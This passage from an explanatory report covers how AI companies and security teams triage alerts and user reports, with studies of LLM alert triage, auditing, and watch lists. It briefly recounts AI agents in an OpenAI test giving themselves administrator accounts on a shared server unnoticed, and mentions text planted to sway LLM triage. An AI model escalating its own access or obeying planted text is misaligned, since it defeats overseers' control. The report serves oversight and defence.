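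If a dozen people discussed the Tumbler Ridge account, lack of time can hardly explain the decision, since very few signals get that much attention. More time might have helped the reviewers understand the user better, but under the old threshold a credible threat would still not have gone to the police without signs that an attack was imminent.

The decision on 27 June is the best candidate for a failure that more time would have prevented. Agents had given themselves administrator accounts on the shared server the day before the alert. Responders found evidence of this on 5 July, so a few more hours examining the server in June might have revealed it eight days earlier. This assumes the responders stopped looking because they were busy. If they stopped because they thought they had found a harmless explanation, they would have spent any extra hours on another alert.

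Authority is harder to assess. The on-call staff "advised" that the run could continue, which may mean that someone else had the final say. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone wanted to stop the test but lacked the power to do so. But its promise to clarify who can stop or restart a run suggests that this was unclear. Adding analysts would not have made it clearer, and could have made it easier for each of them to assume that the decision was someone else's.

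Connecting related signals takes little time if an organisation keeps its records in order. Before restarting the tests on 7 July, someone could have searched for every alert and staff report from the previous two months that mentioned the same server. The search might have taken ten minutes and should have found the responders' findings from 27 June. It would have found the May sighting only if the team that saw the agents had recorded it somewhere the July responders could search.

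## Can AI systems do the sorting?

Software can search two months of records for every mention of one server in seconds, so this is an obvious job to automate. Ranking a queue is harder, and closing cases that no person will look at again is harder still. Companies now use AI for both, but the evidence is much better for automatic ranking than for automatic closing.

### How Microsoft ranks a queue

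Adaptive Incident Prioritization, a ranking system built by Freitas and colleagues, orders the queue in Microsoft Defender for tens of thousands of organisations. It ranks bundles of related alerts, which Microsoft calls incidents, and treats each incident as a list of components, such as the detector that fired, the severity label, the attacker's technique or the involvement of an important machine.

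A component's rarity is the logarithm of the ratio of all past incidents to those that contained the component. With natural logarithms, a component found in 10% of incidents has a rarity of 2.3, and a component found in 0.1% has a rarity of 6.9. Microsoft recalculates the rarities daily from the previous 30 days of incidents across its customers.

The system then multiplies each component's rarity by a count that levels off as occurrences increase. If a component occurs f times in an incident of average length, it counts as 3f/(f + 2). One occurrence counts as 1, two count as 1.5 and ten count as 2.5, and the figure never reaches 3. The incident's score is the sum of these products.

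Repeated evidence counts for less because the twelfth copy of an alert seldom adds much to the first. In an invented example, three incidents have 12 components each, which is the average number. Failed-login alerts appear in 10% of past incidents, routine software warnings in 50%, the company's login server in 1%, and a password-theft tool in 0.1%.

| Incident | Components | Score if every copy counted fully | Actual score |
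|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 failed-login alerts | 27.6 | 5.9 |
| B | Password-theft tool, login server, 10 routine warnings | 18.4 | 13.2 |
| C | Login server, 11 failed-login alerts | 29.9 | 10.5 |

If every copy counted fully, B would rank last. With the levelling off, it ranks first, where most analysts would want a password-theft tool on a login server.

Each component counts for somewhat less in a longer incident. A long incident may come from ransomware spreading through a company or from one noisy detector, so Freitas and colleagues settled on a half-strength correction for length.

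Rarity alone can also be misleading, because a customer's home-made detector may attach unusual labels to trivial events. Microsoft's security researchers therefore give some components a multiplier between 0.1 and 2, mostly to reduce the weight of unhelpful ones. The system also keeps only the three rarest components of each type from each alert, because a few alerts carried as many as 94 technique labels.

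The score is a sum, so the software can show an analyst which components put an incident at the top. All 17 customers who answered a survey said this helped them understand the score, though satisfied customers may have been more likely to answer.

### How well the ranking matches experts

To test the system, security experts went through the entire queue at each of 1,000 organisations and chose the incidents that analysts should look at first. They did not see the scores. The table gives the share of each method's top ten that was also in the experts' top ten.

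| Method | Match with the experts' top ten |
|---|---|
| Random order | 9.5% |
| Time of arrival | 13.7% |
| Severity | 52.1% |
| Standard formula, without Microsoft's additions | 78.6% |
| Standard formula with the experts' multipliers | 90.3% |
| Full system | 92.8% |

Sorting by time was barely better than shuffling the queue, while sorting by severity put about five of the right ten incidents at the top. The difference is large enough to matter to any team that still works through its queue in order of arrival.

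Most of the improvement over the standard formula came from the multipliers, which Microsoft has not published. A company that copied the formula without experts to adjust it should expect a match closer to 79%. The test measures agreement with experts about urgency, not success at finding real attacks or preventing harm. If the experts underrate some kind of attack, a system can score well by underrating it too.

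Freitas and colleagues also found that, after the launch, analysts opened the details of 5.8% more of the system's top ten incidents than of the ten that severity order would have put first. But analysts were looking at the system's order, and people tend to click on whatever is at the top. Users kept that order in 97.4% of sessions, which could mean that they liked it or that they never thought to change it.

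The system cannot rank attacks that raised no alert. It also ignores any component it has not seen before until the next round of training. This prevents a meaningless new label from being ranked too high, but the first sign of a new kind of attack may add nothing to the score for a day.

### Language models that judge alerts

Ranking leaves every case open, so a language model that investigates and closes alerts could save far more time, but researchers have seldom tested one on a real queue. In a survey, Ndichu and colleagues found 87 core studies of AI for sorting security alerts, published up to spring 2026. Only nine used data from real operations, and Ndichu and colleagues disclose that four of those were by members of their own team. The other 78 relied on public test data, simulations or small invented examples. About two-thirds of the studies on filtering used recordings of network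 traffic from 2017 and 2018, which contain no alerts.

Old data can make a method look better than it is. Without the secret multipliers, Microsoft's ranking matched the experts' top ten 98.9% of the time on a public set of older queues, but 79.3% of the time on live queues.

The studies with real staff mostly tested language models as assistants. In a 2023 Microsoft trial with 149 novices, summarised by Ndichu and colleagues, those who had the company's Copilot assistant did security tasks about 26% faster and 7% more accurately than those without it. But Microsoft was testing its own product, the participants knew whether they had it, and novices have more to gain from help than experienced analysts do. Microsoft's 2024 study of live security teams found that organisations resolved incidents about 30% faster after adopting the assistant, but these organisations had chosen to adopt it, may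 have made other improvements at the same time, and may have closed some cases wrongly.

In a field study, 45 analysts at one organisation put 3,090 questions to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest share, 31%, concerned what a command does or how to write one. The analysts mainly wanted help making sense of evidence and seldom asked the model for the final decision. None of these studies let a model close cases by itself and then compared its closures with those of analysts on the same queue.

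Laboratory tests of models that do decide have produced very different results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged 100 alerts, half of them real, and got 96 right. All four errors were harmless alerts that it mistook for attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a much smaller model, got 75 right. Even the better result would leave analysts with many false alarms in an ordinary queue. If ten of 1,000 alerts were real, a model with the same error rates would flag all ten and about 79 harmless ones.

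Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, set a harder task. They replayed four days of activity from a test network, which gave them 1,247 alerts, 225 of them connected to an attack. The model received only the alert and had to search the logs for anything else it needed. They tried five common ways of organising the investigation, all with the same model, and these missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

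The results of the two tests probably differ in part because the first supplied a recording of the relevant traffic, while the second left the model to decide where to look. When its searches found nothing, the model usually treated that as evidence that the alert was harmless. In such cases, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result may only mean that the model searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

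Asking the model to check its own work made it less accurate. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system that divides the work among four agents. The first proposes a decision, the second searches for evidence, the third challenges the proposal without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and the fourth decides. The fourth requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. The system missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

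The improvement is less impressive than it looks. A one-line instruction to escalate every alert from two web server detection rules would have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts with no false alarms. Nobody would have known to write that instruction in advance, but it shows how uniform the attacks were. The researchers also designed the system after studying mistakes on the same alerts. The study is therefore good evidence of how these agents fail, but much weaker evidence of how well the new design would work elsewhere.

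Some of the published evidence is even weaker. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a language-model agent that got all six invented alerts right. A simple set of rules had missed one of the four real alerts, so the agent detected just one more. An agent that is right 61% of the time would still get all six right about one time in 20. *CORTEX* (2025), which collected its investigation procedures from real companies, also found that several cooperating agents raise fewer false alarms than a single agent.

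### A filter for abusive images

Recognising one kind of content is a narrower job than investigating an alert, and software has done it for longer. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that looks for previously unknown images of child sexual abuse. The company estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

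Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, so precision would rise from 20% to 38%. Reviewers would have 480 fewer images to look at, which matters especially because the work is distressing. The 48% reduction is OpenAI's own estimate, but fal, an outside company that tested the classifier, found that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were new abusive images.

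A filter's overall detection rate can hide a group that it serves badly. OpenAI published detection rates for abusive images by the estimated race of the child, and Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out a large gap in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other groups. The miss rate was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high for Black children. The test images may not be typical. Other developers do not publish such figures, so nobody knows whether their tools are better or worse. Any team that buys a filter should ask for its miss rate for each group of people and each type of report.

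### When people defer to the machine

The usual safeguard is to have a person approve what the software recommends. This works only if the person would notice a bad recommendation, and experiments give reason to doubt that they would. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something the gauges clearly contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

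Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the AI rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Junior analysts do most of the first sorting in security teams, so the figures for the least experienced radiologists may be more relevant.

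Careful checking would prevent many of these errors, but it uses up the time that the software was meant to save. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring the speedup by dividing the time an investigation takes by hand by the time it takes with AI, including waiting for the answer, verifying it, switching between tools and finishing what remains. Suppose an alert takes 20 minutes by hand. With an assistant, an analyst spends one minute waiting, eight verifying, two switching between tools and five finishing, which saves four minutes. If verifying takes 13 minutes, the total rises to 21 and the analyst would have been quicker alone.

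An analyst can also write down a judgement before seeing the software's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people accepted wrong AI advice less often with steps like this than with explanations alone. Participants liked these steps less, however, and a team that used them for every alert would lose much of the time the software saved. They make most sense when wrongly closing an alert could do serious harm.

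### Errors that stay out of sight

If software wrongly closes a case, perhaps nobody ever reads the report, whereas a colleague may remember a case that a person closed a month earlier. The team sees only a shorter queue and higher precision, with no sign of the mistake. Many systems also learn from analysts' past decisions, so if tired analysts have dismissed a type of complaint for a year, the software will learn to dismiss it faster. Only audits of closed cases would reveal this.

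Systems that learn from past cases also do best on familiar ones. Ndichu and colleagues describe models that work in one organisation and fail in another because they have learned local patterns, for example that alerts from a certain machine are always harmless. Only one of the 87 studies tested a method in more than one environment. The problem is worse for AI risks, because a model update can produce a kind of failure that is not in the sorting software's training data, and the software may then put reports of it near the bottom of the queue.

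People who want to avoid attention can also exploit a ranking. Freitas and colleagues recognise that attackers might avoid the signals with the most weight, or produce so many of one signal that it no longer seems rare. Language models are also vulnerable to text written to influence their decision, which may appear in the material they examine. Ndichu and colleagues found that researchers rarely test sorting systems against opponents who adapt.

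Spending a small share of analyst time on randomly chosen cases is a useful defence, because opponents cannot predict which cases will be chosen. Limiting how much any one sender or account can affect the ranking also makes flooding less effective, though a determined group can use many accounts.

### Reports that only people make

Even a perfect sorting system can sort only the signals that reach it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examined incidents at Microsoft, found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Monitors also raised more false alarms in the AI services (11.0% compared with 3.8%), and incidents there took about 70% longer to bring under control.

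These were mostly technical faults. Half were slow or degraded service, about a third were failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved wrong or unusable output from the model. The study therefore can't establish how often monitors miss harmful advice or a false medical record. They probably miss these more often than technical faults, because a fluent false statement looks like any other sentence, whereas it is easy to detect automatically that a server has stopped responding. Sidhu and colleagues similarly say that harms spread thinly over many people may come to light only when someone complains.

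A company that automates its sorting should still let users, staff and outsiders write to a person. It should also avoid training its software only on alerts from its monitors, or the software may learn to dismiss reports that don't resemble those alerts, such as a letter from a clinic.

### AI-written bug reports at curl

AI can also lengthen the queue, because it makes reports much quicker to write. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports appeared to be worthless AI output. Only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Each report took three or four members of the security team half an hour or more. At three people and half an hour each, the team was spending about 30 person-hours for every real vulnerability.

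Stenberg stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026, to remove the incentive to send in guesses. During the spring he said that the obviously worthless reports had largely disappeared, but that he had a different problem because people were using better AI tools to send well-researched reports faster than ever. Ending the payments may explain some of the improvement, though better models surely explain part of it too.

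The results from Anthropic's scanning service are consistent with this, since 24% of its reports that curl's maintainers had finished assessing described real flaws. That figure covers a single source, so it is not directly comparable with the 5% for reports from all sources in 2025.

Better reports have not reduced the maintainers' work. A volunteer can reject nonsense in a few minutes, but disproving a plausible false report takes hours, and every real problem needs a fix.

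Software can do part of this sorting if the sender supplies something it can test. A maintainer can require each report to include a small program that triggers the flaw, and have a computer run it in isolation before anyone reads the text. An AI company could do the same with jailbreak reports by asking for the exact prompt and running it 20 times. Many reports of harm, including the clinic's letter, can't come with such a test, so a team that required one with every report would exclude the people least able to write a test.

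### What to automate now

How far a team can trust software with a triage step depends mainly on whether a person would notice a mistake in time to correct it.

| Step | Can software do it alone? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting logs, account details and earlier reports | Yes | The analyst can see which searches found nothing |
| Merging exact duplicates | Yes | The original reports remain available |
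| Ranking open cases | Yes | Some analyst time goes to cases outside the ranking |
| Pausing an account briefly | For narrow, well-tested categories | The pause ends automatically and the user can appeal |
| Closing repeats of a harmless case that an analyst has settled | Usually | Someone checks a sample |
| Closing a new or serious kind of case | No | Software can prepare the evidence |
| Calling the police or accusing someone publicly | No | A person reads the whole conversation first |
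| Choosing weights and thresholds | No | Senior staff decide and record their reasons |

OpenAI already automates short suspensions. When someone tries to find abusive material in ChatGPT, the company shows a warning, removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, Newsroom America reports.

Automatic closing is the hardest step to judge, but the earlier arithmetic helps. If an analyst's hour is worth two points, a ten-minute check uses a third of a point. If acting on a real case would avoid two points of harm, software can close such cases unread if fewer than one in six is real. If acting would avoid 2,000 points, as a call to the police might in the stabbing case, software can close them unread only if fewer than about one in 6,000 is real.

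The best system in the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues closed about 1,017 alerts. Seven of them, or one in 145, belonged to the attack. Attack alerts were unusually common in that test. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1% of cases in the queue were real, about one in 3,200 closed cases would be real. That rate is low enough for most minor complaints, but about twice the limit for a possible stabbing.

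## How can a team find out what its triage misses?

Tsegai and colleagues could count their system's errors because they knew in advance which alerts belonged to an attack. A team with a live queue doesn't know this in advance. It learns the truth mainly about the cases it investigates, and it usually stops investigating a case once it closes it.

### Records that flatter the rules

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. Judges don't release defendants at random, so the record of those released is a poor guide to what the others would have done. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a test can look more or less accurate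 than it is when doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they selected.

Child abuse hotlines are a closer match for a triage queue, because staff learn the outcomes of only the calls they investigate. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated this restriction, and every method that learned from outcomes became less accurate.

In an invented example, an AI company receives 1,000 signals. It investigates the 200 from named senders and closes the 800 anonymous ones unread.

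| | Signals | Real | Real cases the company knows about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named, investigated | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Anonymous, closed | 800 | 40 | 0 |

The company's records contain 40 real cases, all from named senders, so its miss rate appears to be zero. It is actually 50%.

Comparing analysts can reveal some of what triage misses. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which starts with the most lenient decision-maker, in this case the analyst who investigates the most signals. Suppose a company assigns signals to two analysts at random. One investigates 50 of every 100 and finds ten real cases, while the other investigates 30 and finds seven. The company's software then picks 30 of the first analyst's 50. If those 30 include nine of the ten real cases, the software chooses better than the second analyst for the same number of investigations. Nobody has to guess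 how a closed case would have turned out, but the method can't find real cases that the first analyst closed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also uses differences between decision-makers to estimate errors across all cases, but says that an exact answer requires overly strong assumptions.

### Auditing closed cases

The most direct way to find what triage misses is to recheck a random sample of closed cases as if they had just arrived. If analysts choose which cases to reopen, they will pick the ones they already had doubts about.

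Suppose a team closes 10,000 cases in a year, audits 300 at random and finds that none was real. If 1% of the closed cases were real, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give the general rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a new operation and might think they never will. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n.

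At 20 minutes per case, the audit takes 100 analyst hours. Even with this result, there could still be about 100 real cases among the 10,000. If the team found 200 real cases that year, another 100 would mean it missed one in three.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they recognise only 70% of the real cases they see, 300 audits count as about 210, and the limit rises to 1.4%. Hiding who closed the case and why helps, since a confident note from a colleague may sway them.

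The upper limit is a poor input to later calculations. If a team audits 30 cases in one category and 300 in another and finds nothing in either, the limits are about 10% and 1%. Ranking the categories by those limits would send analysts to the one they know less about, which may not be the more dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. If the team audits 300 cases in each of ten equal-sized categories and finds nothing, averaging the limits gives 1% for the whole queue, but the 3,000 cases together support a limit of 0.1%.

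*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means starting from what is already known and using the full range of plausible values. If a team claims to know nothing beforehand, its estimate depends on how it represents that ignorance. After 300 clean audits, one standard method gives an expected share of misses of 0.33% and another gives 0.17%. Last year's audits or the record of a similar category would be a better starting point than either.

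### Severe cases and very rare ones

A team can learn more about serious mistakes by auditing severe categories more heavily. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 closed cases are potentially severe. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 15 of them. If all 15 were harmless, up to 18% of the severe cases, or about 90, could still be real risks. If the team instead audits 150 severe and 150 minor cases and finds no real risks, the upper limit for severe cases falls to 2%, or ten cases. The limit for minor cases rises from about 100 to 190, but the tradeoff is usually worthwhile.

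The team must then weight the results by the size of each category. If it finds three real cases among the 150 severe signals it sampled and one among the 150 minor ones, it would estimate ten real cases in the whole severe category and 63 in the minor one, or 73 in total. If it treated the sample as a simple random one, it would estimate 4/300 of 10,000, or 133.

Heavier sampling does not work for very rare catastrophes. If one of the 10,000 closed cases is a real warning of a pathogen release, 300 random audits have a 3% chance of finding it. Sampling the severe category more heavily helps only if somebody recognised the warning as severe. The rarity of real cases also limits what a team can prove about automatic closing. In the earlier stabbing example, software could close cases unread only if fewer than about one in 6,000 was real. Confirming that would require 18,000 audits without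 finding a real case, which would take 6,000 hours. For a category like this, having a second person read every closure makes more sense.

### What the FBI found in its closed files

In 2017, after several attacks by people whose cases it had closed, the FBI had its field offices re-examine every counterterrorism assessment (a first inquiry into a tip) they had closed between 2014 and 2016. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Efforts to Identify Homegrown Violent Extremists through Counterterrorism Assessments* (2020) reports that 6% of these assessments needed more work.

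Reviewers looked for skipped steps, such as an interview or a database search, so the 6% is not the share of closed cases that were real. A careless inquiry can still reach the right answer. Field offices also reviewed their own work, and headquarters checked only a sample.

The follow-up was worse than the review, with nearly 40% of the flagged assessments receiving no attention for 18 months. Staff later decided that two-thirds of these needed further investigation, and some led to new investigations. Some offices blamed the workload. A team that plans an audit should therefore reserve hours for following up on what it finds. If 6% of 300 cases need four more hours each, that adds 72 hours to the original 100.

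Audits also intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. FBI lawyers told field offices not to run new database checks on people whose cases staff had handled properly. Some offices ran them anyway, and in some cases found new information that led them to reopen the file. Just Security criticised such rechecks and argued that part of the theory behind them has no scientific basis. The inspector general recommended settling whether all offices should revisit closed subjects, and that recommendation was still open in August 2025. At an AI company, auditing 300 closed misuse claims may mean reading the private conversations of 300 people, nearly all of them harmless. Removing names first would reduce the intrusion.

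### Planted cases

A team can use planted test cases to measure how many cases it catches. Airports have done this for years. Software inserts a stored image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The research on luggage and breast scans left it uncertain whether planted cases also make people better at finding real ones.

Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. But 51 screeners who rated a sample judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would hide them. The problem affected 65% of the images in trays of loose items but only 8% of those in bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that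 the detection rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. It is still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on planted images also do better in certification tests.

Covert tests with real objects have produced far worse results. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. A source quoted by Fortune (2017) put that year's failure rate at around 80%. These tests covered the equipment and procedures as well as the screeners, and took place in another country, so the gap does not measure how misleading planted images are. But it suggests that a high score on one step is little evidence of how well the whole system works.

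The inspector general told Congress that the US agency responsible had already seen similar failures in its own covert tests (Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*). In 2019 the government's auditors found that the agency had improved its tests but still needed to fix the weaknesses the tests revealed (GAO's *Aviation Security*).

An AI team can make realistic test cases by changing the names and details in old ones. It should insert them where signals first arrive, so that they also test the filter and the ranking. If 40 of 50 test cases lead to the right response, the true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%, and the team can look for the step that missed each of the other ten. Someone who knows which cases are tests must be able to step in before an analyst reports an invented user to the police.

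### What two reviewers both miss

Two people who read the same cases independently can estimate how many real ones they both missed. Ecologists estimate animal numbers in much the same way, by catching some animals, marking them and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 real cases in a pile of closed ones, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 12 of the second's 15, or 80%. If she also found 80% of all the real cases in the pile, it contains 20/0.8, or 25. Together they found 23, so they both missed about two.

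This estimate assumes that a case one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find, but it is usually harder. Suppose there are 100 real cases, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and each reviewer finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each would find 50 cases, with about 41 in common, so the estimated total would be 61. Together they would find 59 and conclude that they had missed two, when they had missed 41.

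The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. It improves if the two reviewers have different strengths, as a security analyst and a nurse would. Two copies of the same language model would be a poor choice because they are likely to miss the same cases. Even without the formula, a large difference between two reviewers' lists shows that the outcome depends heavily on who reads the case.

### Scoring the analysts' forecasts

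If analysts write down the probability that a case is real whenever they close or watch it, the team can later check whether those probabilities were right. If the 300 audited closures had an average probability of 0.5%, the team should expect one or two real cases among them. If it finds six, the analysts are almost certainly too confident when they close cases, because with accurate probabilities fewer than one in 200 such audits would find six or more.

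Individual forecasts are usually measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the case is real and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better. When real cases are rare, almost everyone scores well. If ten of 1,000 cases are real, an analyst who always says 0% scores 0.01, which looks excellent. One who gives the real cases 30% and the others 1% scores 0.005. The second analyst is far more useful, but this is clear only when the two scores are compared. A team should therefore report an analyst's score next to the score from giving every case the base rate, which here is 1%.

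The selective labels problem also affects forecasts. If the team scores only the forecasts for cases it investigated, it learns nothing about the analysts' judgement on the cases they closed, so it also has to score the forecasts for the closed cases it audited at random.

### Replaying past incidents

A team can also run old incidents through its current rules. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported that British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over its failure to warn the police about the shooter. OpenAI has said it would refer the same account today, and a replay of the case could test that claim.

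To make the test fair, the company would remove everything it learned after June 2025, change details that would identify the case, and mix the shooter's account with perhaps 200 others banned the same month. Reviewers who did not know which account was the shooter's would then apply the current rules. The rules would look useful if reviewers referred that account and three others, but if they referred it and 90 others, the company would mainly have lowered its threshold.

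Passing a replay is weak evidence that the rules work if the people who wrote them had studied the incident. Incidents at other companies make a better test, and public trackers list plenty of them. The team should also replay cases it handled well. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had closed its files on two of the men who carried out attacks in 2017, but most of the people behind the plots the authorities stopped in the preceding years were under active investigation. Someone who replayed only the successful attacks might wrongly conclude that MI5 should move most of its staff from open cases to closed ones.

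### Testing the watch list

A watched case's owner, review date and review trigger can each fail. The trigger worked but the review date was too late in the case of Salman Abedi, who bombed a concert in Manchester on 22 May 2017. An automated check of closed files had picked him out as worth another look, but the meeting to discuss him was set for 31 May, The Independent reported.

In 2011, an FBI agent closed an assessment of Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who later became one of the Boston Marathon bombers, but set an alert in case he travelled abroad. There was no agreed response to the alert. Tsarnaev later went to Russia. The agent may never have received the alert, and told investigators that he would not have acted on it because he had closed the assessment. His supervisors thought that the trip warranted further investigation. If the agent had written down in advance how he would respond to a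 trip, he and his supervisors could have discussed their disagreement before Tsarnaev travelled.

After 2017, MI5 set thresholds for closing a file, assigned a regional owner to each closed subject and introduced "tripwires" in data to signal renewed activity (Anderson, 2019, *2017 terrorist attacks MI5 and CTP reviews implementation stock-take*). Unsolicited intelligence about closed subjects, which could previously go unread, now gets the same assessment as other new intelligence.

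Without the closing dates recommended earlier, a watch list can take up all of a team's time. Suppose the two analysts in the invented queue, who have 60 checking hours a week between them, put 20 cases a week on watch and spend 15 minutes a month on each. After a year the list holds 1,040 cases and takes all 60 hours each week. If cases expire after 13 weeks, the list levels off at 260 cases and takes 15 hours a week. If software monitors the triggers and a person checks each case only once, on its expiry date, the list takes five hours a week.

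The team should count how many watched cases later needed action, and how many of those the triggers caught. If ten needed action and the triggers caught three, the triggers are poor. If almost none needed action, the team is probably using the list to avoid closing things. Anderson reports a similar result from British pilot projects in which several agencies pooled what they knew about people whose files MI5 had recently closed and whom it considered high risk. Only 10% to 20% of these people showed more than minimal changes in behaviour, which surprised staff.

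A team can test its triage by reviewing a random sample of closed cases as carefully as the watched ones and comparing how often each group needs action. Equal care matters because people otherwise look harder at watched cases and so find more in them. If 2% of watched cases and 1.5% of closed ones turn out to need action, analysts are hardly better than chance at deciding which to watch.

### What speed and closure targets do

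Targets can distort the records a team uses to judge itself. This happened in the US veterans' hospital system in Phoenix, where waiting times counted towards managers' awards and pay. In 2014 the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general reviewed the cases of 226 patients who had waited for a first appointment. They had waited 115 days on average, but the official data showed 24. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting but were not on the official list.

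A triage team could do the same unintentionally. An analyst with a deadline may leave a difficult report in an inbox until there is time to open a case, so the wait isn't counted. A closure target is worse, because an analyst can close 36 flags or finish one investigation in six hours. An analyst who wants good monthly figures will choose the flags, even if the investigation is worth far more per hour.

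Triage still needs time limits, because nobody can act on a threat until someone reads it. Software can record when each signal first reaches the company, which makes delays harder to hide. The FBI paired a deadline with a measure of quality. Headquarters has to approve or question each proposed closure within 15 days, and field office leaders are also judged on how well their staff carry out assessments. A triage team could publish its audit results alongside its speed. The auditors should not report to the manager whose results they affect, or they may start to find fewer mistakes.

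### Reserving time for random and unfamiliar signals

All of these checks take time from signals that already look urgent. The argument for reserving a fixed share of hours for them is that a team can't discover its mistakes about a kind of signal it never checks. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) compares this to lending, where a bank sees whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan, so a bank that refuses everyone of a certain type never gets evidence that it was wrong. Similarly, the company that closes all anonymous signals could follow that rule for years without seeing a reason to change it.

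The objection is that known threats have to wait. Anderson notes that under MI5's new system, staff who assess reports on closed subjects are not available for priority operations. He could not say whether the extra leads would justify the move. The delay can be large. In the simple queue described earlier, taking 5% of the hours from a team that is busy 90% of the time raises its load to about 95% and doubles the average wait.

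Analysts can keep most of that delay from affecting urgent cases by stopping an audit when such a case arrives. But if other work always comes first, a busy team will never do any audits. A reasonable rule is that managers may postpone audits by up to a month but not cancel them.

For the two invented analysts, 5% is three hours a week, enough for the 300-case audit and about 50 hours of other checks each year. They could spend those 50 hours on unfamiliar signals, such as the first complaints about a new model. They should find new kinds of failure sooner this way than by checking signals at random, but they can't use the results to estimate the overall miss rate.

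At two points an hour, the team forgoes about 300 points a year by keeping the reserve. If it uses the reserve to find one bad rule that was losing ten points a week, fixing that rule recovers the 300 points in 30 weeks. A team whose audits find nothing for two years could reasonably reduce the reserve, then raise it again when a new model or filter makes the old results unreliable.
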